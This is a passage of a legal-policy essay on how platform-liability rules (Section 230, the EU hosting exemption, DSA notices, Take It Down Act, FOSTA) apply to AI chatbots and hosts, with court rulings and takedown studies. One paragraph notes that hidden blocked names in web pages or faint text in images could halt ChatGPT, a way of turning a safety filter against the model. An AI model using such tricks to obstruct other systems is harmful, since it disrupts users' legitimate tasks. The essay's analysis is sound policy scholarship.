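Section 230 protects only providers and users of services that give many people access to a server, a condition that could matter for open-weight models. A chatbot on the internet almost certainly qualifies, but Henderson and colleagues are less sure about a model that runs entirely on a user's own device. They add that a developer could easily meet the condition by having the model contact a server for something trivial, such as the time.

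### How safety work can count against a company

Henderson and colleagues worry that this test rewards companies for doing nothing. If a system finds a web page that encourages suicide and quotes it verbatim, the company may be immune because somebody else wrote the page. If the company instead trains the system to rewrite or avoid such material, it is making editorial decisions about the output. If a harmful answer still gets through, the victim can argue that the company helped to develop it, much as Prodigy's moderation of its message boards exposed it to liability in 1995.

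Safety work can also create evidence of what the company knew. Many claims over speech require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If testers find that a model keeps making a false statement and engineers try to train it away, their records could provide that proof. A company that never tested for false statements would have no such records. Under a negligence rule, the same records might help the company, since testing and correction are evidence of reasonable care.

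The first half of this argument seems weaker for chatbots than for search. If a base model has little immunity, its provider gives up little by making it safer. A search company has more of a choice, since it can either quote sources or write its own text. But copyright law discourages it from relying on quotation, because Section 230 does not cover copyright claims and long quotations are harder to defend as fair use. The problem of incriminating records, by contrast, affects every provider that tests its models.

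Henderson and colleagues propose Section 230(c)(2) as a remedy. It protects good-faith steps to restrict objectionable material, even material the company made itself. They argue that courts should read it to mean that trying to remove false speech cannot increase a provider's liability, but they concede that courts may not extend it to messages a company has written by hand. Other scholars read the statute's phrase "otherwise objectionable" more narrowly, so that it might not cover false statements at all.

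Subsection (c)(2) could also protect a provider from a user who sues because the model refused a request, but it does much less against a victim who sues over an answer the model gave. If courts deny chatbots protection under (c)(1) but grant it under (c)(2), a provider would be safer refusing a doubtful request than answering it.

### The argument over authorship

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks the statute clearly protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating the content. He said in 2023 that Section 230 therefore "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT's output is illegal, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that year at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and analysing other people's content,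 though neither his remark nor Cox's binds a court.

The case for immunity emphasizes the user's role. Jess Miers, then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", as GZERO Media reported in *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. On this view, the law should hold the user responsible. The argument works better for deliberate misuse than for a model's mistakes, because a user who requests a threatening letter supplies what makes it unlawful, while one who asks an innocent question about a stranger does not.

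Companies might also argue that a model only remixes what others wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and they are still liable for libel. The remix argument is particularly weak if the false claim did not exist before the model produced it.

Volokh's main concern is that immunity for the company would leave some victims with nobody to sue. A person libelled by a forum user can at least sue that user, but when a model invents a libel in reply to an innocent question, there is no other author. Treating the chatbot itself as the "other" content provider would not help the victim, since a chatbot has no money to pay damages. Volokh's argument is weaker in cases of misuse, where the victim can sue the user, unless the user can't pay damages either.

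Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. She therefore considers providers partial creators who fall outside Section 230. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

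Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts could treat the model and the prompting user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. This may best describe how people use these systems. But it would not help providers under the current statute, because a company that creates content "in part" has no immunity for it, even if the user contributed most of it. Miers's proposal would extend immunity to such content.

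Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, which would have excluded generative AI from the immunity, but that Congress did not pass it. Henderson and colleagues oppose a blanket exclusion, partly because some systems only quote other sources and partly because the exclusion could spread to other technologies that rely on Section 230. Reason adds that smaller companies might decide the legal risk was too great and withdraw useful tools. Both prefer to let courts look at how a given system works, although that would leave companies uncertain for longer.

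### *Bouck v. Meta*

A March 2026 ruling about advertisements is the closest a US court has come to deciding the point. Investors said scammers had used Facebook and Instagram ads to lure them into WhatsApp groups, where they were persuaded to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. They sued Meta, which owns all three services. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision by Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court in northern California.

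The investors pointed to three of Meta's advertising tools. One chooses the layout, and another combines images and text that the advertiser supplies. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to create new text and images. A Reuters journalist tested it by requesting an ad asking users if they were interested in "making 10% weekly returns". The tool also produced new lines, including one that invited people tired of living paycheck to paycheck to earn a steady weekly income with a "proven system".

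Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Seeborg rejected this. He accepted that the tool would not have written such language without the scammers' prompting, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". If the investors could prove that Meta's AI wrote some of the fraudulent statements, Section 230 would not protect the company.

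On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same type of fraud. Those plaintiffs said that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim. The main difference between the two cases was whether Meta had helped to write the ads or only to distribute them. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses both decisions.

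*Bouck* is a limited precedent because Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. He also dismissed the case in June, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements about securities. The investors' argument that Meta had helped to write the ads avoided Section 230 but brought their claim within that statute. Even so, the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the Section 230 ruling unprecedented. They note that Seeborg could have said only that Meta contributed materially to the ads, without describing the text as Meta's creation.

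Other decisions suggest where the boundary might be. According to Crowell & Moring, the same California court held in *Ryan v. X* (2024) that a company does not lose the immunity by using AI to moderate users' posts. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the immunity did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, even though a user had made the video. If recommending a video can be a company's own speech, there is a stronger case that an answer its model composes is too.

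A platform can also be both host and author in the same exchange. In an example from Lawfare, a user asks Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether a war video posted on the site is real. The video comes from a third party, but Grok's answer is new information from the platform.

More rulings are likely. Three teenagers have sued xAI, Grok's developer, alleging that the chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual images. Their case could test Section 230 (Miller 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). Suits over violence and self-harm may raise the same question, although OpenAI's reported defence in the Florida shooting case is about foresight and duty. OpenAI also won *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early libel case over ChatGPT, on defamation grounds. Appeals courts may be slow to rule, since the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately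 appeal rulings denying it immunity (Nguyen 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

### Neutral and active hosts in Europe

A similar question arises under European law. The hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the DSA, covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a host must play a neutral role to qualify.

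In *Google France* (2010), trademark owners objected to ads that appeared when people searched for their brands. The court held that Google could use the hosting exemption if its conduct was technical, automatic and passive, so that it had no knowledge of or control over what advertisers stored. Charging for the ads did not make Google active, but helping to draft the advertising message could.

*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) applied the test to a marketplace. eBay did not lose the exemption by storing sellers' offers, setting the terms of its service and taking a fee. It could lose the exemption if it optimized the presentation of particular offers or promoted them, because doing so gave it knowledge of or control over those offers. The court added that even a neutral host loses protection against damages if it knows facts that should have led a diligent business to spot the illegality.

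A chatbot's answer is unlikely to meet even the first condition, since the user provides the prompt and the company's system writes the reply. A recital in the DSA says that the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. Parts of a chatbot service, such as storing files that users upload, could still qualify as hosting.

### The Munich and Berlin rulings

In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) applied this distinction to Google's AI Overviews. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about the overview that appeared when people searched for the company's name with the German word for "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to dubious practices and subscription traps. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

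The publishers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process the email and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text.

The court held that the overviews were Google's own content. They answered the query in their own words, under headings that did not come from the sources. Above all, they included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also worried, like Volokh, about leaving victims without a remedy, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over statements that had never appeared there.

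Google relied on two rulings by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. In 2013 the court found that autocomplete was more than a technical, automatic and passive service, but that Google had to act only once it learned of a violation. In 2018 it limited a search engine's duties over ordinary results to obvious violations that someone had reported. It reasoned that search engines cannot investigate every page they list and that nobody could use the internet without them.

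The Munich judges thought an AI Overview was different on both counts, because people can search perfectly well without one and Google can compare the text with the pages it is based on. Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that an overview is complete in itself and gives readers no reason to check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to.

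The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This was a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, and Google has said it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The order matters less for damages than the headlines suggested, because German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault, and the DSA lets courts order even a protected host to end an infringement. The publishers had complained, so the judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint.

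Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and pointed readers to cheaper "scent twins". As SKW Schwarz explains in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. It reasoned that users would see the text as a search format and that each statement linked to a matching result.

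In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker says the two rulings can be reconciled, and the facts support that. The Berlin overviews largely stayed within their sources, while the Munich ones invented connections, the same difference that Henderson and colleagues considered important for retrieval systems. The legal questions also differed, since one case concerned trademark use and the other false statements. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated response as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

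### Model hubs

The categories of platform law fit model hubs much better. A hub such as Hugging Face stores models that developers upload for other people to download, just as a video site stores its users' videos, so it has a good claim to the hosting exemption in Europe and to immunity in the United States. A developer that trained and uploaded a model is in a different position because it supplied the content.

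Some hubs also run models on their own computers so that visitors can try them. Henderson and colleagues mention Hugging Face's chat service, which at the time offered only models built by others. They think the host probably has Section 230 immunity for the output, while the model's creator may not. The host's protection is less certain in Europe, since the output is not a file that a user uploaded.

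A deployer could make the same argument, that the model provider supplied the text. That would be plausible for a business that passes on another company's model unchanged. It would be much less plausible for a business that told the model to flatter customers or recommend a product, if those instructions made the answer unlawful.

### What remains without the shield

Losing immunity does not make a company liable. Roommates.com won its case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the federal housing law did not apply to people choosing flatmates. A plaintiff suing a model provider would still have to prove every element of the claim. But the company would face the cost of a lawsuit that Section 230 might have ended early, and it can avoid that cost by having its model refuse to answer.

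The older laws therefore remain relevant even if their protections do not apply, because a provider treated as an author still has an incentive to refuse requests. Henderson and colleagues predict that broad liability for defamation could lead to models that generate only nice statements about people, or none at all. Such a model might omit true reports about a sexual predator. Companies might also add more warnings instead of improving accuracy, or avoid finding out what their models generate.

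The Munich case provides limited evidence on this, since it concerns only one company and one false story. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support the claim. A new overview had already replaced the disputed one and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business, so Google's system had corrected the error and still provided information about the publisher.

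The overview could be corrected because its sources showed that it was false. Correction helps less with downstream misuse, where the answer a criminal wants may be entirely accurate. The provider then has to decide whether to give that answer, usually without knowing who is asking.

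## Notice and takedown in Europe, and what a notice could do to a model

Web hosts have long faced a similar decision. When someone complains that a page is unlawful, the host has to act quickly and usually cannot check whether the complaint is correct. European hosts have worked this way since the e-Commerce Directive took effect in 2002, so there is evidence about how they respond.

### One complaint under the Directive

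Suppose a builder complains to a hosting company about a customer's web page that accuses him of taking deposits and disappearing. The complaint may give the company the knowledge that ends its protection from liability. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vague or unsupported complaint does not automatically give a host knowledge, but national courts should take it into account. The company's lawyer cannot tell in advance what a court would decide, so it is safest to assume that the complaint has given the company knowledge.

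The lawyer also cannot tell whether the accusation is true. The page's author might have receipts, but the Directive doesn't require the host to ask for them, or even to tell the author about the complaint. As in the threshold model, nearly all the legal risk comes from leaving the page up. The builder can claim damages if the company keeps the page and the accusation turns out to be false, but he has little left to sue for if the company removes it. The author might sue over the removal for breach of contract, but hosts' standard terms usually let them remove almost anything, and the Directive contains no penalty for removing lawful material.

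### Sham complaints

Researchers have tested this prediction by sending hosts deliberately baseless complaints. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes the best-known test, which Nas ran for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. She put an 1871 text by Multatuli on home pages at ten Dutch internet providers. The text stated that it was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser to a fictitious society then complained from a Hotmail address that the pages infringed the society's copyright.

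Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One took three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". Two others made the complainant fill in a detailed questionnaire, then accepted the false answers. Only XS4ALL showed that it had looked at the page and knew the author was long dead. UPC refused to remove the text because it couldn't verify who was complaining, and Freeler left it up because it never dealt with the complaint.

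Nas had the invented customers ignore all questions, because she wanted to see what the providers would do on their own. Many real customers would have objected, so the 70 percent figure probably overstates how often a false complaint succeeds against an attentive website owner. It is a better guide to what happens when the owner is away, fears a dispute, or has only a few hours to answer.

In 2003, Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung had tried the same thing with one British and one American provider, using a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The British provider removed the chapter almost immediately, while the American one sent back detailed questions, as Ahlert recounted in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (2004). The researchers stopped when they reached the formal declarations that US copyright law requires from complainants, some of them under penalty of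 perjury. Nas notes that the American provider might have removed the chapter if they had continued, since nothing suggested that its staff had read it. Because the test covered only one company per country, it cannot show whether the different responses came from the law or from the two firms' usual practices.

A third experiment went beyond copyright. India's 2011 rules, which drew on the Directive, gave services 36 hours to act on complaints about many kinds of material, including anything "disparaging". Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent flawed complaints to seven prominent services, and six of them removed material. In one complaint, Dara asked a search engine to drop three gambling websites without identifying any unlawful page. The company's lawyers answered that the rules did not apply to search engines, but the company removed the sites anyway. Each site had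 more than 2,000 pages in the search index. Two had sections for games of skill such as chess, and the third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

The only service that refused was an online shop. Dara had complained that a brand of nappies harmed minors because they could give babies rashes, and the shop's lawyers threatened him with legal action. The complaint was plainly frivolous, but the shop also had a product to sell, whereas a news site that deleted two readers' comments had almost nothing to gain by keeping them. Dara concluded that services tend to spend their legal resources on material they consider commercially important, which fits the threshold model well.

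These three experiments covered only nineteen companies in total, and all are more than a decade old. They show that many hosts accepted worthless complaints, but they don't measure how many of the complaints hosts normally receive are worthless.

### Real complaints

The best evidence on that comes from US copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a host that removes material promptly after a complaint. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material within about two weeks unless the complainant sues.

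Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search. All the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems. A team of law researchers read each one and found that nearly 30 percent were of doubtful validity. One request in twenty-five was for the removal of material that did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which would mean about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set.

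People also made mistakes. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70 percent raised serious questions about their validity. However, one person had sent 53 percent of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without her requests, the doubtful share falls to roughly a third.

According to a critique on a University of Akron blog, the main sample contained only 1,826 requests, nearly all about one search engine, and does not support general conclusions about the copyright system. The study also examined requests rather than removals, so it does not show how many of the doubtful requests Google accepted. Multiplying its 30 percent by the 70 percent from the Dutch experiment would not give a valid rate of over-removal, because the two studies involved different hosts, laws and complaints.

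Daphne Keller, who used to handle removal requests at Google, collected this and other studies in a review for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2021). One of the more reassuring studies looked at requests to remove Israeli websites from Google's search results. Among the requests that were about copyright, at least 88 percent identified clear infringements and only 5 percent targeted material that was probably lawful. Keller warns that most of the research concerns copyright, that many of the researchers were advocates or academics with an interest in free expression, and that few people have studied how often hosts ignore valid complaints.

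The DMCA's counter-notice procedure has done little to correct mistakes. Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in their samples, and the companies they interviewed called the procedure impractical. In a survey by Jon Penney that Keller describes, only 34 percent of respondents said they would challenge a removal they thought was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing, which suggests that a right to object may protect some users much better than others.

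### Lawful comments in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. A company that systematically failed to do so risked a fine of up to €50 million. The DSA has since replaced most of the act.

For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023, and recorded which ones disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts then assessed the deleted comments and found that, in Germany, 99.7 percent of those deleted from Facebook and 98.9 percent from YouTube were lawful.

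| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Lawful share of those | YouTube comments deleted | Lawful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may explain Germany's high figures, but the study cannot show this. Its method could not distinguish deletions by the platform from those by the page's owner or the commenter. The deleted comments also included spam, which is usually lawful. If very few comments are illegal, close to 100 percent of deleted comments would be lawful even if deletion were random. Deletion rates also weren't consistently higher in Germany. German YouTube channels lost the most comments, but German Facebook pages lost only half as many as French ones.

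Platforms also have their own rules against insults, nudity and spam, and they can delete a lawful comment for breaking them. Meta reported that it found 88.8 to 94.8 percent of the material it acted on in mid-2023 before any user complained. A company might write stricter rules because it fears the law, but data from one summer cannot show whether this happens.

Other evidence on NetzDG is mixed. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, complained that Facebook made the legal complaint form hard to use and preferred to delete posts under its own standards, which carried no risk of fines. Google and Twitter rejected almost four-fifths of the NetzDG complaints they received. They had far more lawyers than a small Dutch host, and the act punished systematic failure instead of individual errors.

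An official evaluation for the justice ministry said that, without a full review of the deleted content, the idea that NetzDG caused systematic over-removal was mere speculation. FDP (2021), a parliamentary question from the German liberal party, contrasted this with a newer study led by the law professor Marc Liesching, which set out criteria for judging the content itself. The evaluation's conclusion is fair, but the same lack of data means nobody can rule out over-removal.

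### Monitoring and knowledge in the EU courts

Because the Directive bans general monitoring, a complaint about one post does not oblige a host to search every user's posts for similar ones. *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) concerned a Facebook user who had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Court of Justice held that a national court could nonetheless order Facebook to remove identical posts by anyone, and equivalent posts that conveyed essentially the same message. The order had to describe the equivalent posts precisely enough for automated tools to find them without Facebook making its own legal assessment. But such tools may also delete a news report that quotes the insult.

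*Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, went further. In 2018 an unknown person used a Romanian online marketplace to falsely advertise a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the marketplace was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Operators like it cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid their GDPR duties. Before publication, they must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, they must refuse the advertisement unless another GDPR exception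 applies.

The facts show that quick removal can do little for a victim once copies have spread. But heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* points out that verifying identities in advance requires the operator to collect more sensitive data. A marketplace could avoid that work by refusing every advertisement for sexual services, including those that people post about themselves.

Two rulings from 2026 have made the hosting exemption harder to claim. In the first, in June, the driving app Coyote objected to French rules against sharing the location of certain police checks. The Court held that a service loses the exemption if it controls users' information, even if it doesn't know about the illegal content. An algorithm that determines how and in what order the service spreads the information can amount to such control, as Sousa explained in *CJEU* (2026). Categorizing or indexing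 the information does not, according to the law firm De Bandt's summary, *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*.

Most social networks rank posts with algorithms, so the ruling could affect nearly all of them. The lawyer Peter Church (2026), in *EU*, concluded that the exemption may be of little use to many modern platforms. The ruling interpreted the old Directive, and Church thinks the Court could rule differently under the DSA, which imposes many duties in return for protection. *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour*, by the law firm Simkins, notes that a service with such control loses the benefit of the monitoring ban as well as the exemption.

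The second ruling, in July, was about what a platform knows of the content it hosts. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. Before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, Google had reviewed the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their metadata. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) explains that such a review gives a company specific knowledge of the essential content, so the company can no longer claim to be a neutral intermediary. The Italian court still has to check whether Google could reasonably have missed what the channel was about.

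Some model providers similarly review a deployer's planned product before giving the deployer access to a model. If European courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a provider that vetted its business customers would face a greater risk of liability than one that accepted everybody, because it would know more about their products.

### The DSA's corrections

The DSA addresses several of the weaknesses that Nas and Dara exposed. A complaint to a host must now explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and include a statement of good faith and, in most cases, the complainant's name and email address. The complaint gives the host knowledge of the illegality only if a diligent company could recognize it without a detailed legal examination. In the builder's case, a complaint that only contradicted the author's account would probably not be enough.

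After restricting material, the host must normally send the affected user a statement of reasons. Online platforms, other than small ones, must also offer a free internal appeal and cannot let software alone decide it. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, usually at the platform's expense, but the body's decision is not binding. Platforms must warn and then suspend people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints.

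Evidence on whether this works is limited but somewhat encouraging. The European Commission reports that dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not necessarily mean that half of all removals are wrong. The number of disputes is also tiny compared with the millions of decisions platforms make every day.

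A 2020 French government survey, which Keller also describes, gives a better idea of how many people appeal. Among internet users whose uploads a platform had blocked, 58 percent contested the most recent decision and 56 percent of those succeeded, so about a third of the blocked users got their material back. That is a much better result than DMCA counter-notices have achieved, but about two-fifths of the users did not appeal.

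Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested the incentives in a laboratory experiment. Participants playing content creators could pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an outside body, and participants playing platforms had to refund the deposit if the challenge succeeded. Wrongful removals therefore cost platforms money, and the share of correct decisions rose significantly. The DSA's dispute bodies create a similar cost, but a laboratory game leaves out a platform's fear of a large lawsuit for leaving unlawful content up.

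Formal rights are also worth less if the company makes them hard to use. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it confusing to report illegal content, and that their appeals did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Meta disputed this. The sanction for abusive complainants applies only to people who are frequently and obviously wrong, so it would not deter someone who sends a single false complaint under an invented name.

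### A complaint about a model

A DSA complaint has to give the exact location of the illegal content, usually a web address, but a false statement in a chatbot's answer has no such address. One user in twenty may get an answer falsely stating that a certain man went to prison, worded differently each time, and engineers can't find and delete a file that contains the accusation.

The provider can retrain the model, but this takes time and may change unrelated answers. If the model drew on an unreliable website, the provider can exclude that site from the model's searches. It can also add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, most simply by looking for the person's name.

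The European privacy group noyb described this problem in a 2024 complaint about ChatGPT. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth, which the chatbot repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but could not stop the wrong date without blocking everything else about him.

In late November 2024, users discovered that OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from writing the name "David Mayer". The chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to do so. Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that December that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Turley,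 an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block.

These filters affected everyone who shared one of the names. Edwards gave the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. ChatGPT could also fail to read a web page that mentioned a blocked name, so a website owner could add one to keep the chatbot away. A researcher ended a conversation by showing ChatGPT an image with one of the names in barely visible type.

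The blocks did not cover OpenAI's API, so a deployer's product might still repeat the false story about Hood. ChatGPT's filter also blocked Hood's record as a whistleblower along with the false story, whereas a host that removes one false page leaves true pages about the same person online.

To prevent downstream misuse, a provider may have to block a whole topic or capability. Suppose someone uses an image generator to turn a woman's photograph into a nude, then posts it. A platform can delete that image. The generator's provider could try to recognize her face in later requests, but it would need to store data about her face, and the block would protect only her. It could instead stop the model from undressing anyone in a photograph. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to do this without the subject's consent, so the block would affect few legitimate uses. A complaint that a gunman got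 advice from a model on which ammunition to use is harder to act on, because blocking the topic would also affect hunters and sport shooters.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who opposed immunity for invented libels, proposed a narrower duty, which he called notice-and-blocking, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Someone who learns that a model is producing a false accusation would notify the company, which would have to take reasonable steps to block it. If the company did nothing, the victim could use the notice to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, which public figures must prove in US libel cases.

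Volokh's best examples involve invented quotations. If a model attributes an accusation to a Reuters article that does not exist, the company can fairly easily check whether the article exists, without investigating the underlying events as the builder's host would have to. The rule would also allow a first mistake, so it should cause less over-refusal than making the company pay for every false statement.

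However, many complaints will be harder to check. A politician may object to an accurate summary of an old scandal, and the company will be tempted to block it. The appeals court in *Zeran* rejected liability after notice partly because a service facing many complaints has a natural incentive to remove posts whether or not they are defamatory. The danger is greater in one respect for a model, because a chatbot's answer has no author who might defend it, as a web page does.

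Blocking also works less reliably than deletion. A filter that looks for exact words will miss a paraphrase, and a broader filter will block true statements as well. Volokh asks for reasonable measures, not perfect ones, but a company that isn't sure what a jury will consider reasonable has a good reason to block the person's name.

A dispute between Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, and Meta illustrates both risks. In August 2024, Starbuck told Meta that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to the complaint he filed in April 2025, the false statements continued for months, and Meta eventually responded by keeping his name out of the chatbot's written answers. If his account is right, Meta did too little at first and later blocked more than the false statements. The parties settled in August 2025, so no court decided what his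 notice required Meta to do.

Notice-and-blocking therefore seems most useful when a complaint identifies a specific claim that the company can check. Limiting the duty to that claim would be safer, because a company could not then comply by blocking everything about the person. Even then, notice-and-blocking would do little about downstream misuse, in which the user wants the harmful answer and the victim usually learns of the misuse too late to complain.

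### The Take It Down Act

Congress adopted a much faster procedure for intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have also had to run a removal procedure. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives information to help the platform find it, and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

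The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, and victims cannot sue a platform for breaching it. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The act gives the person who posted the image no right to a counter-notice and contains no specific penalty for false requests. The incentives resemble those that Nas criticized in 2004, but platforms also face a short deadline.

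| Procedure | What a complaint must contain | Time to act | Reply by the person who posted | Sanction for false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Commerce Directive | Not specified | "Expeditiously" | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| DMCA | Details of the work and the copy; formal declarations | "Expeditiously" | Counter-notice | Damages for knowing misrepresentation |
| DSA | Reasons, exact location, good-faith statement | "Timely" decision | Reasons and, on most platforms, appeal | Suspension for frequent abuse |
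| Take It Down Act | Signature, location, good-faith statement | 48 hours | None | None specific |

Haste is easier to justify here than in copyright. An intimate image can spread within hours, as the false advertisement in *Russmedia* did, and a victim gains little from a removal that comes weeks later. Wrongly deleting such an image also usually harms the public less than deleting a true report about a dishonest builder. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that people could use the procedure against lawful material, including satire, journalism and consensual pornography. A platform with two days to decide cannot easily tell whether an adult performer agreed to publication.

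The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' material, and to services that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent. Internet access companies and email services are exempt, as are sites that mainly offer material they select themselves. X therefore has to remove a fake nude that a user posts, whether the user made it with Grok or with another tool. A chatbot that answers people privately is probably not covered as a forum. An app built to undress people in photographs might be covered as a service that regularly makes intimate images available without consent.

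The act requires even a covered service to remove only the reported image and its identical copies. It doesn't require the provider to change the model that made the image, so the same prompt could produce a slightly different image a minute later.

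## What FOSTA did to websites and to sex workers

FOSTA threatened website operators with prison but did not list any steps that would protect a site with sexual advertising from prosecution. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, specifies what a platform must do after a complaint and by when.

### Why sites closed whole sections

The Senate passed FOSTA on March 21, 2018. Within two days Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its entire US personals section, including the pages for people who wanted an ordinary date or a platonic friend. It told visitors that it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. Reddit banned four forums that sex workers used. CityVibe and Escorts in College, two sites for prostitution ads, also shut down within days of the bill's passage, according to Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce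 Violence Against Women?*

Craigslist's decision fits the threshold model closely. Personal ads were free, so the company earned almost nothing from them directly. Keeping them risked prison sentences for managers and lawsuits that could have endangered the job and housing ads that paid for the site. With so little to gain, Craigslist had reason to close the section even if the chance of prosecution was tiny.

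A better filter would not have solved the problem. US law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or a person under 18. Justice Department officials said that ads rarely, if ever, show that trafficking is taking place, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A trafficker may hint at a victim's age with a phrase like "new in town", but an adult who has just moved might write the same thing. The new crime also covers prostitution without trafficking, so a site that could identify every victim would still have faced legal risk from its other escort ads.

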